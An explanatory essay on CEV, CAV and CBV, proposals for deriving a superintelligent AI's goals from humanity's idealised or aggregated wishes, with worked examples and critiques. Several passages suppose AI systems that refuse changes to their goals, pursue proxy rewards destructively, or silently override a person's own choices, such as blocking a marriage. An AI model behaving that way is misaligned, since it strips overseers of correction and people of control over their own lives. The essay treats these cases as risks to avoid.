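# Coherent Extrapolated, Aggregated and Blended Volition as ways to give an AI human values

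## The problem of choosing an AI's goals, and three answers to it

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) and Coherent Blended Volition (CBV) are three proposals for how a very advanced artificial intelligence could take its goals from humanity instead of from a list that its programmers write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, published CEV in 2004. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build such a system himself, answered with CAV in 2010, and he and his colleague Joel Pitt proposed CBV in 2012. All three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human mental work, especially AGI that has grown far more capable than its makers. They are proposals for the goals of what Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI, a very powerful AI that acts for human benefit.

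### Rational pursuit, stable goals and goal content

An AI's goals are only part of what makes it safe or dangerous. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) divides building a beneficial AGI into three problems. The first is to design an architecture that will very probably pursue its goals rationally, given the information it has. The second is to ensure that the AGI keeps to the spirit of its goals when it meets radically unfamiliar circumstances or revises its own ideas or source code. The third, goal content, is to choose goals that would benefit people if the AGI kept them and pursued them rationally.

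CEV, CAV and CBV address only the content of an AGI's goals. Even the best goals don't help if the AGI pursues them erratically or loses them the first time it rewrites itself. Goertzel wasn't very worried about the first problem, because he expected OpenCog, his own open-source AGI design, to pursue its goals rationally. He thought the main open question was whether goals would stay stable, and he left it for a later post.

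Six years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had ranked his own list of problems by difficulty. He called keeping a well-specified goal intact through self-modification relatively straightforward, at least in theory. He placed choosing "something nice to do with the AI" in the middle. The hardest was designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out the human species by default. An AI whose goal is a reward button, which users press when it pleases them, may fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers standing for total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. Goertzel's division does not list this danger separately. His goal-content problem covers it by implication, since goals like these benefit nobody, but readers can easily overlook how demanding it is to require beneficial goals.

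Yudkowsky introduced his proposal by warning readers not to take too much interest in it. He wrote that saying what one wants from a Friendly AI is like explaining why one wants to fly to London, when the real work is explaining a Boeing 747. People argue about the destination because that is the easy part. He also announced that people on SL4, a mailing list where they discussed these ideas, would have to donate to the Singularity Institute if they wanted to speculate there about what CEV would decide. The rates ranged from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass "until the Singularity", the expected arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

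But he did not think anyone could skip the choice. A project that solves every technical problem and then gives its superintelligence a bad task has still failed, and he thought most successful revolutions go wrong at exactly that point.

### The case against a list of principles

Yudkowsky objected to the obvious way of choosing an AI's goals, which is to write down a few good principles. He argued that such lists leave out most of what people value and offer no remedy if the people who wrote them were wrong. He mockingly called these schemes the "Four Great Moral Principles" and the "Ten Commandments", and put Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in the same class.

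To see the scale of the omission, suppose that a sum could represent everything a human being cares about:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Here *x* is a way the world might go, and each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. (The figure of 245 is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky says plainly that human psychology does not run on utility functions.) Now the programmers transfer rough copies of ten drives, and the AI maximises

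$$V(x) = V_1(x) + V_2(x) + \dots + V_{10}(x)$$

Some trouble arises where $V_1$, a rough copy of $U_1$, differs from it. Much more arises because the AI gives no weight to $U_{11}$ through $U_{245}$. It will accept any loss on those 235 drives for the slightest gain on its ten. If the ten include safety but not liberty, the AI will keep people from harm even if that means taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky pointed to *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect humans from pain and distress but care nothing for the other things humans love.

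That version is generous because it assumes the ten drives are transferred successfully. People who propose lists usually want to transfer ten moral *statements*, without the emotions that tell a human listener how to interpret them. They imagine how an attentive human student would understand the commandments and assume that an AI would understand them the same way, which Yudkowsky called anthropomorphism.

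Longer lists of values do not obviously avoid this problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of CEV that Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2023, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of ends-in-themselves. The list begins with life, consciousness and activity, health and strength, pleasures, and happiness, and continues for 25 more items. It is surely still incomplete, and on Arbital's account the only way to complete it is to analyse human minds. Even a complete list would reflect people's values at one time, and their descendants might predictably want to change it.

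Yudkowsky's complaint about error was that everyone had a brilliant set of principles and nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. The programmers might not be the wisest members of the species. Even the wisest humans might choose wrongly, or humanity might outgrow their philosophy in a few million years. Legislators face the same risk, but they can amend their laws. A self-modifying AI that maximises a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, because a different goal would lead to worse results by the standard of its current one. A solution to the problem of stable goals would therefore preserve a mistaken list of principles as faithfully as a good one, which makes the complaint more serious.

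Arbital's example is the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Someone who proposes "liberal democratic values" today is in a similar position if they would want to adjust the definition after more discussion. Letting the AI's values drift does not solve the problem, because not every change is an improvement. The Greeks would have needed an instruction that could lead to better answers than their own. A machine would also have to be able to compute it, which rules out telling the machine to do what is right.

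These objections apply most strongly to a list meant to be the whole purpose of an AI powerful enough to remake the world. They apply less to a short list for a machine with a narrow job. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) cite Ronald Arkin's work on formal values for military robots as an attempt at such near-term guidance. For AGI, they largely agree with Yudkowsky and see reasonably strong arguments that human values are too complex for any compact set of formal logical rules.

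Both camps had short lists of their own. In 2006, Goertzel summarized Friendliness as "Joy, Growth and Freedom". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky listed the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, and added that he meant this summary for fellow humans, not for a young AI.

### Indirect normativity

If programmers should not state the goals, they can try to give the AI a way of finding them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity and discusses it in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The standard example, according to Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, is a specification that refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) had already described CEV as a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want an AI to have, and contrasted it with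 programming in any particular moral theory.

Giving an AI a procedure for working out its values is attractive because people who disagree about values might still agree on the procedure, at least while nobody has seen what it produces. Arbital illustrates this with two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass. One believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would want an AI built with the other's figure or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they could agree to give the AI some version of probability theory and a preference for simpler hypotheses, and let it work out the mass.

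Moral disputes are less like scientific ones than this analogy suggests. An electron has a mass whatever the two scientists think, but it is much less clear that two people in a moral dispute are asking the same question, or that it has one answer. Arbital concedes that people are probably not all implicitly asking the same moral questions, so two people might expect their idealised wishes to differ.

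Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference is a further argument for the indirect route. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. This is a reason to let the AI work out the answer once it has the right question, but the principle doesn't supply that question. A superintelligence might know exactly what people value and have no interest in providing it.

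The programmers therefore remain responsible for deciding whose minds the AI consults, whether it takes people's wishes as they are or tries to improve them, and how it combines conflicting wishes. Yudkowsky admitted this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argued that programmers who must make that decision can at least avoid giving themselves a larger vote than anyone else.

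### How the three proposals came about

CEV grew out of three years of work on Friendly AI. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced a first draft to a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and in June he released the near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. It dealt mainly with how to design goal systems, but it already raised the worry behind CEV. Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. In 2004 he said that he had shied away from the question of content and worked on structure instead.

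The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) in May 2004. Under CEV, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up farther together. It would act where those predicted wishes strongly agree. Yudkowsky meant this only as an "initial dynamic", a first process that might replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer. The Arbital version adds that CEV is too complicated for anyone's first advanced AI but might suit a second one, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

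Goertzel had ties to this work. The opening page of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* quotes him calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a university profile from around 2008, lists him as chief executive of the AI company Novamente, originator of OpenCog and Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. According to radical_negative_one's Alignment Forum entry, *Ben Goertzel*, the Institute and Novamente both funded OpenCog that year, but Goertzel disagreed with the Institute's arguments about the need for Friendly AI.

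Goertzel published Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) on his blog on 12 March 2010. It keeps the word "volition" but gives it a more ordinary meaning, roughly what a person actually chooses. An algorithm would search for one set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and close to the sets people already hold. Goertzel did not claim that CAV was provably safe, and doubted that Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) would be either. He thought CAV's advantage was that researchers could build a simplified prototype with the tools they had.

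CBV appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in February 2012. Goertzel and Pitt had given up on guarantees and instead proposed nine ways to improve the odds of a good outcome. CBV belongs to the sixth, which is to foster deep discussion between people with divergent views. The discussion would produce a "conceptual blend", a new whole built from the essential parts of several outlooks, and each party would have to agree that the blend kept enough of its own. Goertzel and Pitt present CBV as a better name for the idea behind CAV, which readers had mistaken for simple averaging. CBV also differs from CAV in that people do the combining, which Goertzel had earlier given to an algorithm.

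| Proposal | What it takes from people | What happens to it | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | Detailed models of their minds | Prediction of what they would want under better conditions, then a search for strong agreement | A highly capable AI |
| CAV (2010) | The goals and beliefs they hold now | A search for one compact, consistent set close to all of them | An optimisation algorithm, with settings that people choose |
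| CBV (2012) | Their differing outlooks, as they express them to one another | Blending into a new whole that the parties accept | People in discussion, with internet tools and perhaps an AI moderator |

CEV is the clearest case of indirect normativity, since it appeals to what people would want under idealised conditions. CAV fits the label only loosely, because it takes people more or less as they are. The label hardly applies to CBV, because people work out the shared values themselves and then give them to the AI.

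Goertzel and Pitt use one example to distinguish Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) from Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV). Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians, but he deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave the desire out of Bob's contribution because of that aspiration. CAV would leave it out of humanity's goals because it is presumably rare and does not belong in the most compact and coherent account of what humans value. If most people wanted the Martians dead, there would be much less reason to exclude the desire under CAV, but the result under CEV would still depend on what sort of people they hoped to become.

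## How Coherent Extrapolated Volition works out what one person would want

An AI running Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) has to predict what each person would want under better conditions before it can look for agreement among people. Yudkowsky introduces this step with the example of a man named Fred, who has to choose between two boxes.

### A decision and a volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is box A, but in a sense he still wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

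Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what went wrong. First, box A disappoints Fred, and box B would have made him happier. Second, he will predictably regret choosing A, but would never have regretted choosing B. Third, he really wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Fourth, he would have asked for B if he had known a simple fact, the diamond's location.

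All four tests favor box B here, but they are different tests. An empty box would pass the first if a drug made Fred delighted with it. The result of the second depends on which later version of Fred looks back. CEV mostly relies on the fourth, which is about what he would choose if something about him were different.

A friend who knows Fred's volition must still decide how to help him. The friend could advise him to ask for B, let him look inside both boxes, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

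The case is persuasive partly because Fred wants a diamond both before and after he learns the fact. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) wonders whether theories based on an idealised self draw too much of their appeal from cases like this, where better information only helps someone get what they already want. In most of the cases that matter, a person has conflicting wishes and the idealisation has to favour some over others, as CEV's later clauses do.

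### What the AI would predict

The AI would have to infer Fred's volition, because nobody can read it directly off his brain. It would start with a model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain state, and add what it knows about the world, such as where the diamond is. It would then use some procedure to work out what an improved Fred would choose. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic", but he warns that the name doesn't guarantee that it finds a person's volition. The term "volition-extrapolating dynamic" could also be applied to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

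Yudkowsky explained the extrapolation by describing an ideal experiment for the AI to approximate. Someone inserts new knowledge into a person's mind, has the person think for a year, or sees what their opinions become after fifty years of growing up. The AI would estimate the result without doing any of this to the actual person. (The section on building CEV discusses whether it could do so without creating a simulated person.) Yudkowsky wanted the question to have a factual answer that an AI could approximate with ordinary probabilistic reasoning.

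That works only after somebody has decided which changes to the mind are improvements. Two AIs could agree about what Fred would say after a year of thought and after a year of propaganda, and still not know which prediction to use. Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. It suggests that programmers may need to start with an AI that can learn what people mean by their instructions, and then teach it those terms.

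There was also some confusion in 2004 about whether the AI should predict what people would *want* or what they would *decide*. Yudkowsky (2004) addressed this in a June mailing-list reply, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. People have no utility function, meaning a score for every outcome, so the AI can't simply be given a person's function. Yudkowsky instead proposed treating a human as a decision process that outputs preferences, and asking what the extrapolated process would decide. This covers choices that a fixed score describes badly, such as whether to look for the best possible outcome or settle for a good enough one.

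He also saw a danger in treating people's utility functions as data for the AI to satisfy, because such an AI could alter people to make their wishes easier to satisfy. He therefore wanted the AI's own decision process to approximate the decisions of extrapolated humanity, which presumably would not decide to be altered this way.

### The clauses of the definition

The definition of CEV is a string of short clauses, which Yudkowsky calls poetic and then explains one at a time.

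The **knew more** clause covers the case of the boxes. Arbital gives an everyday example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator contains only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. The clause does not always produce a clear answer. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant if he found box A empty. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition on the matter is muddled.

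**Thought faster** covers what you would want if you had more time to think. If you wanted to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, after another week of thought you would predictably see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking *smarter*, including straightforward ways of giving an existing mind more computing power or more neurons. Arbital puts more weight on considering arguments. For example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give up the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations.

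The clauses "knew more" and "thought faster" have more outside support than the others. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, published as *Position* (2026), argues that accuracy and competence help with almost any goal, that both clauses already presuppose them, and that people can check them against the world today. People have no comparable way to check whether someone has become a better person.

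Yudkowsky bases the clause "were more the people we wished we were" on the observation that everybody has parts of themselves they would change if they could. He distinguishes "human", what people are, from "humane", what people, being human, wish they were, and wants CEV to include the second. Arbital's restatement replaces this clause with greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

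**"Had grown up farther together"** means that the AI should predict how people would develop while interacting with one another, not in isolation. People change one another, so leaving out their interactions would make the prediction less accurate and would also lose the social influences that make people kinder. Predicting what Fred would want therefore involves predicting the people he would talk to, so no one's volition is wholly individual. Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation may determine that some social forces are not worth including, and that it need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The result of the extrapolation therefore helps choose its own inputs, a difficulty discussed below.

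**"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"** means that your volition should draw only on the desires and traits you would want it to draw on. The AI must therefore work out whether Fred wants a desire to count before it predicts anything that depends on that desire. A companion clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", refers to the process's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

### Fred and Steve

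Yudkowsky's fullest example of a wish to be better is about murder. In its simple form, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to kill Steve and consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not be helping Fred. (Yudkowsky points out that he would refuse anyway, on ethical grounds of his own. He is asking only whether the killing would count as help.)

In the harder version, Fred has *decided* to kill Steve. When asked why, he says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds a moral belief that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and a hope that he will someday grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It also finds, from how Fred reached his decision, that he wants Steve dead because he hates him and that his stated reason is a rationalisation.

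The AI then makes two predictions. In the first, Fred grows over the years, and his wish to be free of hatred deepens, even after he discovers that celestial beings of pure energy are a myth. In the second, the AI models Fred with less hatred, and he repudiates his plan to kill Steve and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, even though he has decided to do it.

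The horror alone does not justify that conclusion. If the AI had weakened Fred's scruples and left his hatred alone, the resulting Fred might have regretted his earlier hesitation. An AI can produce regret in either direction by choosing what to change. Reducing Fred's hatred is an improvement because Fred, as he is now, already hopes to lose it and thinks it a bad reason to kill.

Carlsmith questions this step. If someone has a cruel desire and also a desire not to have it, both are just desires, and he asks why the second should eliminate the first. In the Steve case, Fred has the second desire, but he is also deceiving himself about his reasons. He would therefore be misled if he acted on his stated reason, even if desires about desires have no special authority. But the details of the case favor the method. If Fred knew that he hated Steve and was proud of it, he would have no second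 desire for the AI to extrapolate. Goertzel's variant, discussed in the next section, concerns a marriage instead of a murder and is less favorable to the method.

A proposal from 2026 shows how much depends on who does the looking back. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) scores a course of events τ by how a person would judge it from their preferences θ at a later time *T*:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$$

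The score is in effect a measure of regret. It is high when the person at *T* would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low when they stably endorse what happened. Suppose Fred kills Steve and goes on hating him for the rest of his life. Fred's preferences at *T* contain no regret, so the killing gets a low score. Under CEV, the regret Fred would feel if he stopped hating Steve would still count against the killing, even though he never stops. CEV can therefore take account of regret that a person never feels, but this also means Fred can never confirm the prediction by waiting to see how he feels.

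### Spread, muddle and distance

Predictions about what an improved self would want vary greatly in reliability. Yudkowsky tracks this with three quantities, which he describes as ad hoc and probably in need of replacement.

Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, from facts the AI doesn't know, or from calculations too large to carry out. More information and computing power would help with the last two but could not remove the first.

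The wish to be a better person can increase spread or reduce it. If you haven't decided what sort of person to become, that one uncertainty may affect millions of later choices. On the other hand, you may be torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City when a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. (Yudkowsky says he means no insult to Australia.)

Muddle is how far a wish contradicts itself. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain that you wanted one if you didn't get it. A muddled wish gives the AI little to act on and counts for less when it conflicts with someone else's clear wish. A helper can still do something for a person whose wishes are muddled. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person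 takes, work out which they would enjoy most, or explain the circularity and ask again. It could also let them choose their own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned, since their dislike of poison isn't muddled.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were.

| Distance | How the present person would receive the explanation | Example |
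|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | No explanation needed, since this is the actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | Would readily agree | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | Would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred does not want Steve dead |
| Long | Would find it blankly incomprehensible | A far-future self attaches huge value to cheesecake |

The Steve case is a medium-distance extrapolation because present-day Fred believes his own rationalisation, so nobody could talk him out of the killing by telling him a simple fact. He would first have to recognise his hatred and then lose some of it. Yudkowsky suspects that this classification depends partly on what people are used to. If they routinely modified their own minds, he thinks, they would see Fred's regret after losing his hatred as much like his regret after opening an empty box, and would call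 the extrapolation short-distance.

All three quantities weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a prohibition. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that humanity's unimaginably distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no present person could follow. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake. The AI should require high predictability before it steers people towards something specific, and much less before it heeds a warning, because forbidding one narrow outcome leaves most of the future open.

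The argument depends on the forbidden outcome being narrow, but some warnings would cover much more. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools among the practices that future people might see as crimes. Forbidding either would change nearly everyone's life on the advice of extrapolated selves they might not understand.

He also gave no formula for any of this and didn't say how quickly a wish loses force with distance. Two days after writing the essay, he was no longer sure that the initial dynamic should contain the rules about influence. He worried that they would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better, and said the initial dynamic might include them only if they did not have that effect.

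### A range of possibilities

For one person, CEV therefore extrapolates what Yudkowsky calls "a spread-out range of possibilities" rather than a single verdict from an ideal Fred. He says quantum uncertainty may leave no definite answer even in principle. He thinks it is impossible to predict that you will walk into a particular barbershop in Spokane five years from now. The AI can instead hope to predict abstract features of the outcome that hold across most of the ways a person might develop.

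The example again uses Fred, now a hunter-gatherer from the "Islets of Langerhans" (a joke, since these are clusters of cells in the pancreas) who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education to work out what code his volition would write for a Friendly AI. Different possible Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of it. But he doesn't want anyone to build an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips. That wish follows straightforwardly from what he already cares about, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

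Where the range stays wide, the AI should leave options open and wait for the person to decide. In a remark quoted on the CEV page of LessWrong, a discussion forum, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated wishes, not that those wishes will be coherent. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, sets itself apart from CEV by not assuming that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. CEV doesn't strictly need that assumption either, at least for one person. It needs enough agreement among the person's possible futures to give the AI something to do.

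### Starting from the present person

One reader, Samantha Atkins, suggested to Yudkowsky that a few rare people might have a better vision than the majority, perhaps one that most humans would come to share once they were wise enough. He replied by asking how the AI would know what "wiser" means. It can learn this only from human judgments of wisdom, and it cannot start with the judgments of wiser people, because it needs a standard to identify them. He illustrated the problem with a made-up word, "flongy". Nobody can find out what it means by asking how they would define it if they were flongier.

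He thought the AI could avoid the circle by taking the steps in order. It first predicts a version of you that knows more and thinks faster, and finds out how that version would define wisdom. It then predicts a version that is wiser by this definition, finds out how *that* version would define wisdom, and continues, keeping track of the growing distance from the real you. In symbols, let $P_0$ be the present person, $K$ the addition of knowledge and thinking time, $W(P)$ the definition of wisdom that person $P$ would choose, and $E$ the improvement of a person by a given definition:

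$$P_1 = K(P_0), \qquad P_{n+1} = E(P_n, W(P_n))$$

The process may reach a steady state, where another round changes nothing. For Yudkowsky, the extrapolation has to climb from your current self, because your volition "cannot reach down like a skyhook" and lift it up.

Carlsmith explains that looking for any final self who approves of the process that produced it is far too easy a test to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment they learned what matters. Starting from the present person and going step by step rules out this kind of jump, provided that each step is a real improvement by the standard in force when the AI takes it.

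But present people don't always have a definite standard. Carlsmith notes that someone may be torn about what kind of person to become, as well as what to do, and may give different answers depending on which books they have read lately. It is also unclear when the extrapolation should stop. Even if ten copies of you settled a question after a thousand years of reflection, a hundred copies might catch a mistake that the ten had missed. There is a practical reason to stop eventually, because the further the AI extrapolates from the present person, the less it is allowed to do based on the result.

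The clause about which desires count raises the same difficulty. Fred wants to kill Steve, and the AI has to find out whether he wants that desire included in his volition. He may well say yes now, because he thinks he is protecting people, but he would say no if he learned that he is acting out of hatred. So the AI has to improve Fred's self-knowledge before it settles the question, even though the clause is supposed to govern how the AI extrapolates him.

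More generally, the order of the improvements can change what a person ends up wanting. The following example is not Yudkowsky's. Maria wishes she were more loyal to her family, but she doesn't know that her brother has been cheating strangers out of their savings.

Suppose the AI adds the facts first. Maria learns about the fraud, is appalled, and now wishes she were fairer instead of more loyal. The AI extrapolates a fairer Maria, who wants her brother to confess and repay his victims.

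Now suppose the AI starts with Maria's character. It predicts the deeply loyal person she currently hopes to be, and only then adds the facts. This Maria is also appalled and wants the fraud to stop, but she thinks families should protect their own and wants the matter kept quiet.

Writing $m$ for Maria today, $F$ for adding the facts and $C$ for moving her towards the character she wishes for at that moment,

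$$C(F(m)) \neq F(C(m))$$

Both versions of Maria know the same facts, and each is the person she wishes to be, so further rounds of extrapolation would change neither. Today's Maria could understand both, so their distance from her is no reason to choose one over the other.

Carlsmith expects that such path-dependence may persist even among fully informed selves. Real people acquire many of their values this way. For example, someone might start reading Seneca because they fell in love with a person who loves the Stoics. Carlsmith also allows that path-dependence may not matter much, because most orders might lead to similar values, or because nearly all the idealised selves might be worth listening to even if they disagree about a good deal. Nobody has the evidence to say how often people are like Maria. An AI could not try every order, because even ten separate improvements can be made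 in more than 3.6 million orders.

Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement across humanity, and to have it give up if the second failed too. He ruled out searching through all possible orders and wanted the AI to accept the first adequate answer, which limits how far anyone could search for an order that gives the result they want. These rules don't help when the AI considers only Maria, because agreement with other people isn't evidence of which order is right for her. The AI would have to count the difference between the two orders' results as spread in her volition. Both versions of her want the fraud to stop, so the AI could treat that as her wish and let her decide about a confession.

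## Whether the idealised self speaks for the actual person

An AI might predict perfectly what an improved version of Fred would want and still have no right to act on it. Goertzel made this point in 2010 by rewriting Yudkowsky's example in which an AI concludes that Fred doesn't really want to kill Steve. He kept almost all of the wording but changed the subject from murder to marriage.

### Fred and Susie

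In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Fred decides to marry Susie and says it is because she is so smart and sexy. The AI looks inside his mind and finds a moral belief that sex appeal is never an appropriate reason to marry, and a hope of growing into a celestial being of pure energy who feels no lust. It also finds that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and that the rest is rationalisation. When the AI models a Fred with less of this unconscious attraction, that Fred repudiates the marriage and is disgusted with his earlier self. The marriage is therefore excluded from Fred's volition by the same reasoning that excluded the murder of Steve.

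Many readers who accept the verdict on the murder will balk at the one on the wedding, partly because almost everyone thinks somebody should stop a murder whatever the murderer wants. Yudkowsky tried to exclude this by asking only whether the killing would help Fred, but it is hard to forget about Steve. The wedding has no victim, so the verdict on it depends entirely on the claim that the improved Fred knows best what Fred wants.

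Fred's hope of losing his lust is also weaker support than it looks for leaving the attraction out of his volition, because people often hope to become purer someday without wanting anyone to act on that hope now. CEV requires the AI to check whether Fred wants the attraction left out, but Goertzel doesn't say whether he does.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a marriage case used to support idealisation. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. It seems right to prefer what she would want if she knew, because the missing fact matters to her own hopes for the marriage. Goertzel never says that Fred and Susie would be unhappy. Fred doesn't know the source of his attraction, but he might learn it and marry her anyway. In that case, the AI could get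 a different answer only by changing what attracts him and then consulting the changed man. An idealised self that only knows more has a much better claim to speak for someone than one that also has a different character.

### Paternalism

Goertzel wrote that he would be extremely wary of any being that extrapolated his volition in this way and then imposed the result on him, telling him it was what he really wanted. He supposed most people would feel the same. He also thought Yudkowsky had stretched the word "volition" too far. If Fred wants to kill Steve and marry Susie, that is his volition in the ordinary sense, even if an idealised Fred would want something else.

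Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. Society recognises a few dangerous exceptions, such as parents and children. He proposed the rule because humans extrapolate one another unreliably and have an evolved tendency to meddle in others' lives "for their own good".

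Yudkowsky did not apply the same rule to an AI. Suppose Fred owns a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky didn't think giving Fred such a genie would help him, and he saw little moral difference between murder by genie and murder by bullet.

Both reasons for human restraint concern defects in the helper that a well-built superintelligence might not have. But Goertzel's wariness doesn't depend on them. Fred could be certain that the AI had predicted him correctly and still object to being overruled about his own wedding. The genie example shows that obedience can be disastrous when a wish would kill someone, but it gives much less reason to overrule a wish whose main risk is a bad marriage.

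The rules about distance don't help Fred much here either, since distance weakens warnings less than positive commands. The rules would protect him from an AI trying to steer him into a life he couldn't understand, but they would protect him less from an AI trying to stop one marriage, because Yudkowsky wanted improved selves to be able to send messages like "You're going to predictably regret that!"

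Other people's wishes give Fred more protection. CEV acts only where extrapolated wishes agree across humanity, and few strangers have any view about Susie, though billions may have one about whether machines should veto marriages. Yudkowsky suggested that CEV should choose a small set of universal background rules, which people could learn and understand, instead of optimising every detail of individual lives. Fred's freedom to marry would then depend on how much other people's extrapolated selves value being left alone.

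If humanity's extrapolated volition is that nobody should act on extrapolated volitions, CEV replaces itself with something people do want or shuts down. So if Goertzel is right that most people share his wariness, and they would keep it after learning and thinking more, CEV never gets as far as Fred's wedding. But if the AI predicts that they would change their minds, their objections today may count for little.

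Asked what would happen if a person disagreed with CEV, Yudkowsky replied that it has "no moral authority" unless one is foolish enough to regard it as a god. He felt no obligation to move his opinions towards it, and said he needed to make his own decisions so that he could someday "grow up and vote". He guessed that CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, and wrote that they need a CEV that "will shut up and help".

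This rules out the AI that Goertzel imagined, which lectures Fred about what he really wants, but it still allows an AI to silently prevent the wedding, and Fred might like that even less. Even without moral authority over Fred's opinions, the AI would have just as much power over his life. Yudkowsky justified that power by appealing to fairness between people, not by saying that an improved Fred outranks Fred. Somebody's choices will shape the first superintelligence, and he called implementing CEV "just my attempt not to be a jerk". Someone could accept that argument and still reject the AI's verdict on Susie.

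### Many possible Freds

Goertzel saw the appeal of consulting "the Fred that Fred would like to be", but he doubted there is only one. If Fred is inconsistent, he might develop into many different people, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his mind. Goertzel also doubted that today's Fred would regard all, or even any, of them as himself.

If the AI averages these future Freds, it must choose a kind of average, and the choice can decide the answer. Suppose (the numbers are only an illustration) that there are two equally likely future Freds. If Fred marries Susie, one of them will rate his life at 10 and the other at 1. If he stays single, both will rate it at 5. One family of averages, which Goertzel mentions among the settings of his own proposal, is

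$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $x_i$ is the rating given by the *i*-th future Fred. With $p = 1$, the ordinary average, marriage scores 5.5 and beats staying single. With $p = -1$, which gives more weight to low ratings, it scores about 1.8 and loses. In Goertzel's words, a weighting parameter could settle whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

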